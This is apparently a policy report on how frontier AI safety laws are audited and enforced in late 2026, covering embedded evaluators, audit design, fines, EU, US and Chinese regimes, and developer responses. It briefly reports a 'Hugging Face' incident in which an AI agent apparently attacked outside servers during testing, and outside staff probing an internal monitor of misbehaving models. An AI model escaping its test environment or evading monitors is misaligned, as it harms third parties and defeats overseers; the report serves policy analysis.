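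METR has called for investigators to have more access than this. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI later let one employee from METR and one from Redwood spend three weeks trying to defeat its internal system for monitoring misbehaving models, and METR lists several new vulnerabilities among the results. This tested whether the system was adequate, though again OpenAI had to agree to the test.

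### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Such access could help because models can also be dangerous before they are ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose during development. An evaluator inside the company can also check whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond when they see something strange.

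Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

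Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also works with Accenture, which it pays. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it would still risk the partnership by publishing an unwelcome finding.

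OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls only for an external auditor.

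Formal access is not enough for auditors if staff are afraid to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

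Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether each one holds. This would give embedded evaluation a clear output, but the developer would still need a reason to act on the findings. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Developers choose who examines them under both the Illinois law and the embedded evaluations. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, which had long required certain polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors. The auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as developers will under the Illinois law.

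Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 473 plants to the existing system or a reformed one for two years. (The separate study of government inspections described in the previous section used some of the same plants.) The reformed system had four new features:

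1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so better auditors cannot explain it. Their honesty apparently depended on who hired and paid them.

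Plants in the reformed system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The effect is moderate, but most studies of audits do not measure harm. The plants probably responded because the regulator now knew which of them to penalise.

The Gujarat experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also involved measurements that another engineer could easily repeat, whereas an AI auditor's view of whether a company "substantially complied" is much harder to check. Non-profits like METR also have reputations that cheap pollution auditors lacked. The AI laws nevertheless leave out nearly all of the package that worked in Gujarat.

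| Gujarat reform | Illinois | California's two laws | Embedded evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | No, the developer chooses | No, the client chooses | No, the developer chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No, but the fee may not depend on the result | No, but verification organisations' fees may not depend on the result | No; Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR took no fee for its OpenAI review |
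| Random re-checks | No | No, only investigations of complaints | No |
| Pay for accuracy | No | No | No |

Fully random assignment may be impractical for AI, since there are few auditors and each needs time to learn how a developer works. But a regulator could choose the auditor, as the AI Office already chooses outside experts when it evaluates a model. A central pool of audit fees would also be easy to set up in Illinois, where the state will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the act and could collect audit fees the same way. The most useful reform for AI laws to copy would be re-checks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of an auditor's tests or rereads some of the same logs, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones.

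### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf. American law allows this delegation because the FAA has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers.

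Three official reviews criticised the arrangement:

- The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of international aviation regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.
- The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. It cited an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure.
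- The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020, 2021) found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators that they did not.

The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone did not cause the crashes. Congress kept the system afterwards, but a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

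Illinois auditors will be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because they will come from outside the company. But the FAA could examine any document it wanted, while Illinois officials can't count on seeing an unredacted audit, so the officials will have little chance of noticing if an auditor misses something.

The late change to MCAS also illustrates a weakness of annual audits, since a developer may retrain a model or loosen its monitoring a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues recommend three measures that Illinois does not require: auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, those conclusions should lapse when the conditions change, and major releases and serious incidents should trigger new reviews.

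### Are there enough auditors?

CNBC lists METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small evaluators, most of them non-profits. METR is working with Anthropic and OpenAI. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, at a hearing on AB 1405, called an earlier version of the bill premature. The Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits.

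Supporters of audits reply that standards and auditors appear once a law creates demand for them. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. American accounting grew substantially after the securities laws of the 1930s led to compulsory audits of listed companies. But many auditors later sold consulting services to the companies they audited. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many of these services to audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

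Regulators can also require audits before there are enough auditors to do them. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices and relied on private bodies to certify the devices. Too few of these bodies were ready in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028 to prevent device shortages.

Illinois faces a smaller version of this problem because only a few developers will need an audit each year. Large accounting and consulting firms could probably carry out those compliance audits by 2028, with some hired technical help. But nobody yet has reliable methods for some parts of judging adequacy, and a legal duty can't ensure they will be ready on time. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. The first Illinois audits are due a year before California's registry has to open. Whoever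 conducts them will probably set the profession's habits, and the firms best able to audit at scale are used to checking paperwork.

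## Fines, orders and market access

An auditor or inspector can tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, but the developer may still release the model and accept the consequences. Authorities can make that choice more expensive with a fine. Some can also order the developer to change the model or take it off the market.

### When a fine deters

Economists usually analyse fines with a simple condition that goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, F the fine and p the chance that the firm has to pay it. Let L be the other losses the firm expects from the breach, such as legal costs and lost customers. A firm that cares only about money will obey the rule if

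p × F + L > G

Suppose a developer discovers just before a launch that a safeguard it promised does not work. Fixing it would delay the release and cost $200 million. If a fine is the only loss the developer risks by releasing on time, a $1 million fine cannot deter it, because even a certain fine would leave it $199 million better off than fixing the safeguard. A $600 million fine deters it if the chance of paying is more than one in three. If the developer also expects to lose $50 million in other ways, a chance of just over one in four is enough.

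Small fines can therefore work if the other losses are large, which seems to depend on who the breach harms. Pollution mostly harms strangers, and Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that American companies caught polluting lost about as much stock market value as they had to pay in legal costs and penalties, so damage to their reputations cost them almost nothing extra. False accounts harm the people a company needs money from, and Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that companies that misled investors lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties.

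Catastrophic AI risk is like pollution in that most of the possible victims are not the developer's customers. But a business that lets a developer's AI agents into its computer systems has reason to worry if that developer's agents have broken into someone else's.

A larger fine also gives a developer more reason to hide a breach, which matters when regulators learn of most incidents from the developer. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that firms that report their own breaches should pay slightly less than the penalty they would otherwise expect. If the fine is $600 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected penalty is $150 million. If the developer can report the breach and pay $149 million instead, it has a reason to report and almost as much reason as before to avoid the breach. None of the four frontier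 AI laws sets out such a discount.

The condition leaves out motives other than money. Many managers obey laws with trivial fines because they think they should, or because their staff would object if they didn't. The condition is most useful for judging cases where safety and profit clearly conflict.

### The maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue | Equivalent in sales |
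| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |

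On these figures, only the European fine could by itself deter the developer in the example. The €15 million alternative matters for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

The state bills originally set higher maximum penalties. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the first version of New York's act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced penalties "modest". Even the original penalties would have been far too small to outweigh a gain of $200 million.

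SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would instead have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the caps would be $100 million and $300 million. A $300 million penalty would deter our developer if the chance of paying it was above two in three.

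A state could obtain large fines by counting many violations. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer ran a model for 200 days without a promised safeguard and a court treated each day as a separate violation, the maximum would be $200 million. The court might well refuse to count that way. The Illinois drafters set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement but set the penalties for other breaches per violation, which suggests they chose not to charge by the day for those breaches.

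Legal requirements also make the European maximum fine harder to reach. Under Article 101, the European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. It must then weigh the seriousness and duration of the breach, and take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

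### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that does not comply faces the same maximum fine as for the original breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

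Losing a market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in Europe, losing that market for six months would cost it about $2 billion, more than three times the largest fine. Unlike a fine, an order to withdraw the model also keeps it from European users while its problem remains.

Italy has shown that such pressure can work quickly. In March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT there. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored it with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. These changes were easy to make. A developer might hold out longer if the regulator demanded a safeguard that made the model less useful, particularly if European businesses that relied on the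 model were complaining to their governments.

A recall is also much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can remove its own download page but cannot delete copies that people have already made.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering those services to the public. In practice the filing works like a licence, because a service cannot launch without it. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it.

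A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out the assessment in detail. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The European and American laws have no performance targets with pass marks like these. However, most of the risks the standard tests for concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The system shows that a government can make developers pass a test before release, but it provides little evidence about whether such a test would catch a model capable of escaping human control.

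Of the states, Illinois comes closest to setting a condition on market access. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers details such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not the safety of its models. A developer that operated without one for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

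### Models used only inside the company

Regulators' powers over the market are weakest against a model that its developer never sells. The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A developer has not supplied a model that only its own staff use, so the Commission cannot withdraw or recall it.

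The Commission might still be able to order a developer to reduce the risk, depending on whether the Act's duties cover the model. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That supports an order against a developer that uses its most capable model internally to write software. But the recital also excludes research and development before a release, and a developer could describe much of its internal use that way. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles lack.

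China's rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public.

California's fines are much smaller, but they apply more clearly to internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover such use, so the state can fine a developer that ignores its framework while using an unreleased model. The act provides only for fines, so to make the company stop, the state needs another law under which a court can issue orders.

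### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose that regulators arrange their powers in a pyramid, from mild at the base to severe at the top. Most enforcement takes place at the base, where officials try to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, they move up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, a suspended licence and finally a revoked one. They move back down when the firm starts to cooperate.

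The argument for escalating penalties is that neither persuasion nor punishment works well alone. Regulators who always punish spend heavily on lawyers and make well-meaning firms resentful, while selfish firms take advantage of regulators who only persuade. If officials can credibly threaten to escalate, even a selfish firm has a reason to cooperate early. Intermediate penalties matter because a regulator whose only severe power is to close a firm will hardly ever use it, and the firm knows that.

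| Regime | Base | Middle | Top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Informal dialogue | Formal requests, binding commitments, fines | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
| California SB 53 | None in the act | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act | Contact with the oversight office | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act |
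| Illinois SB 315 | Contact with the emergency management agency | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Ban on operating without a disclosure statement, backed by $1,000 a day |
| China's generative AI rules | Warnings and orders to correct | Penalties under other laws | Suspending the service |

Of the four Western regimes, the EU has the most complete range of escalating sanctions. The American frontier laws lack the strongest sanctions, so if a developer is willing to pay a $3 million penalty, the state cannot threaten anything stronger under the same act. China uses its power over market access when a provider wants to launch a service, and keeps the other sanctions for services already running.

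Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depends on the regulator having time to escalate. The Commission opened proceedings against X under its rules for online platforms in December 2023 and imposed the first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Developers replace their models every few months, so at that pace the Commission would order a recall only after the model had fallen out of use. It could act sooner in urgent cases by ordering interim measures. The pyramid also suits repeated small breaches better than a single disaster, because escalating after a disaster may achieve little.

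### How one fine affects other firms

A regulator's first fine may have its largest effect on the firms that did not receive it. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) compared how often American pulp and paper mills broke their water pollution permits before and after state or federal regulators fined one of them. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds, and almost all of the drop came from mills that learned the regulator was willing to fine. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

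In a follow-up, *Enforcement and Over-compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that even mills well within their limits cut their discharges further when a regulator fined another mill. Discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that takes fines seriously keeps a larger margin below its limit.

Regulators did not impose these fines at random, and a state may also have become stricter in other ways when it started fining. The mills measured and reported their own discharges, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real. But the results fit the deterrence condition, because a mill can't observe p, the chance of a fine, and raises its estimate when it sees the regulator fine a neighbour.

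Frontier developers would surely notice if one of them were fined, but their reaction would depend on the size of the fine. A higher chance of being fined does little to change their behavior if the fine is tiny. A first penalty of $1 million under SB 53 might persuade other developers to publish a missing report, which costs them almost nothing, but it would not give them a financial reason to delay a release when the delay would cost $200 million. A first fine of several hundred million euros under the AI Act could give them that reason.

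### What authorities had used by December 2026

No authority had announced a fine under any of the four frontier AI laws by early December 2026, and California had apparently not brought a case under SB 53.

American officials have mostly used older laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. CBS News quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

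California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders on monitoring and secure test environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. But courts can count violations of the Unfair Competition Law in other ways, such as by the number of misleading messages a company sent. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading brochures and other communications at $1,250 per violation, for a final penalty of about $302 million.

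Court orders would probably matter more than fines. A court could tell OpenAI how to secure tests of unreleased models, which neither SB 53 nor a European recall can do. But judges know little about containing AI agents, so the terms would probably come from each side's experts or from a settlement.

Bonta may also have influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement. He approved the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for the agreement, which included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. He took a milder step with xAI in January, when he sent the cease and desist letter described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) within days of opening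 an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with the company's Grok model.

Other states have also acted. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August. Eight states sued the company in October under consumer protection laws, but that case concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people and users' mental health, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The case is therefore weak evidence of how states will treat catastrophic risk.

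The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent compulsory demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath.

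The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and a company that breaks the order can face penalties of over $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring a developer to contain its agents could therefore threaten it with serious penalties, but mainly for the next breach. How hard the agency will push is uncertain. Its chairman has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their cybersecurity tests, but he also sits on a White House AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation.

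### Trade pressure on Brussels

Before fining an American developer, the Commission has to consider how Washington will react. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US government denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other Europeans who had worked against online disinformation or hate speech.

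The Commission has fined American companies despite these threats, as the Google case shows. The threats may still have affected the timing or size of fines, but outsiders cannot easily tell. AI is particularly awkward for the Commission because most of the developers with systemic-risk duties are American, and European companies depend on their models. However, a dispute about an agent that attacks other companies' servers is easier to explain to American voters than one about app stores.

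### Federal preemption and the rival bills

American states face a different constraint, because Congress can override their laws. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. California and other states have also opposed possible preemption of their laws through the Federal Communications Commission, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

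The main proposal in Congress began as a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have imposed a three-year ban, which Congress could renew, on state laws about how developers build AI models. The two later split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that federal rules would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while general consumer protection laws would survive. Bonta's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue even if SB 53 fell, although OpenAI might argue that the state was using a consumer law to regulate how the company builds models.

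Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which changed the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

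Obernolte and Trahan's original approach would set a federal ceiling, so Illinois could not keep a stricter rule on model development. Trahan's rewrite would let states keep adding stricter duties or larger fines to a federal minimum. Developers tend to prefer a single national rule because it is cheaper to follow, and a state law can be badly designed. But if a federal ceiling replaced the state laws and the federal agency then did little, nobody else could enforce frontier safety rules.

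Neither version is close to becoming law. Both will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

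## What developers changed, and why

By early December 2026, no developer had paid a fine under any of the four frontier AI laws. The laws could still have changed how developers work, because firms often adjust before a duty takes effect or an official asks questions. Developers changed a lot in 2025 and 2026. They rewrote their safety frameworks, published more about their models, dropped some promises and paused training. It is hard to tell which of these changes the laws caused.

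### What would count as evidence

Bennear could estimate the effect of pollution planning laws because some American states had them and others did not. Frontier AI has no such comparison group, because almost every leading Western developer sells its models in both Europe and California and so faces the same laws. New competitors, serious incidents and much more capable models also appeared at the same time as these laws.

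Even with a comparison group, the small number of firms would make it hard to tell whether a law had an effect. Suppose a law covered three developers and left three similar ones alone, and all three covered firms then improved more than any of the others. If the law had no effect, chance would still produce this result one time in 20.

The timing of a change is also weaker evidence of a law's effect than it seems. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. If a developer revises its framework at random times, twice a year on average, the chance that at least one revision falls within a month of either date is about 49%. A change is more convincing evidence if it matches a specific requirement of the law, especially if firms that were exempt from that requirement did not make the same change.

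Outsiders need to know what a company does as well as what it writes. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* lists three sources for this: what the company discloses, what outside assessors find, and what employees would report if the company were lying. Nearly all the studies so far rely on company disclosures.

### Promises to governments

The earliest large study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined commitments that were not legally binding. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Apple joined in 2024. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

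OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). The other ten ranged from IBM at 53% to Apple at 13%, and the average across all 16 was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

A zero may mean only that the company said nothing in public, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some high scores also mean little. Most companies got the top score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments are vague.

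The study's main weakness as evidence of cause is that it has no baseline, so it cannot show whether a company started a practice because of its promise or already had it. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The 16 companies that agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to set risk thresholds also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Midas Project (2025), the group that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, reported just after the deadline that ten of the 16 had not fully kept the pledge. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. The number of signatories later grew to 20, and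 eight of them had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in early February 2025, in time for the deadline promised in Seoul, which carried no penalties. So when developers publish frameworks around a legal deadline, the threat of a penalty is not the only possible reason.

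Companies themselves supply some of the evidence on whether they carried out their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's overview *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI as having "substantially implemented" its framework, based on xAI's own survey response. Seven months later, the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### The AI Safety Index

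The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, publishes grades for the leading developers about twice a year. For the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

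| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
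| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

SB 53 took effect between the two editions, yet seven of the eight companies graded in both got a lower overall score in the second. This doesn't show that the law failed, because the second edition added indicators on military use and major incidents, and the reviewers may have expected more of companies whose models had become more dangerous. The reviewers only had evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the EU's enforcement powers began.

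The framework grades are easier to compare because they cover the same topics in both editions, but small changes in them mean little. If one of four reviewers becomes stricter by a full letter, the average falls by 0.25, which is most of the step from C+ to C. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework.

Mistral signed the EU Code in full and still came last in the index, perhaps partly because the index rewards publication, which the Code's safety chapter mostly does not require. Mistral raised another objection, telling Axios that its customers decide which safety controls to build around its open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

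The clearest sign that laws have changed what developers do comes from China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline on some indicators than their Western competitors. By 2026 the reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. A law can apparently make companies do the specific things it requires without making them do much else about catastrophic risk.

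### New documents near legal deadlines

The 2026 index also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in barnoldlaw (2026), found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. That year included both the Seoul deadline and the start of the EU's duties, so the annual count cannot separate these possible causes, and individual documents are more informative.

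xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months. It missed its own deadline. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. At the end of July it signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and on 20 August it published both the framework and a report on Grok 4. A voluntary promise had failed to produce the framework by May, and it appeared 18 days after the legal duty began. This is fairly good evidence for the law, although the criticism of Grok 4 probably helped.

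xAI's later models came with reports at release, so its publishing practice seems to have changed. The change in its safety practice is much less clear. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment and no procedure that linked a breached threshold to a decision about release.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It was one of the four risks that the EU Code had listed two months earlier for signatories to consider. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had still not tested its models for manipulation by the time of the 2026 index. We would expect this difference if the Code had influenced Google, but the comparison covers only two companies, and Google had researched manipulation before the Code existed.

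Meta also changed its framework. The February 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and by June 2026 the reviewers credited it with provisions on loss of control. SB 53 covers this risk, so the law is a plausible cause. But Meta had since built a new AI laboratory and started releasing more capable closed models, which would have been reason enough for a new framework.

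Anthropic is the best example of a developer that wrote a new document without changing its practices much. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework because of SB 53. But Anthropic said that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it first published in 2023. The new document made those practices easier for California to enforce, which is useful even if engineers carried on as before.

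Model reports still had gaps. Four months after the EU AI Act's documentation duties began, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero on disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. The Act had not made these facts public, but the scores don't show whether the companies complied with it, because it mostly requires developers to give such information to regulators and to businesses that build on the model.

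### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. The earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new one dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In return, the company promised regular reports on its models' risks and more outside review.

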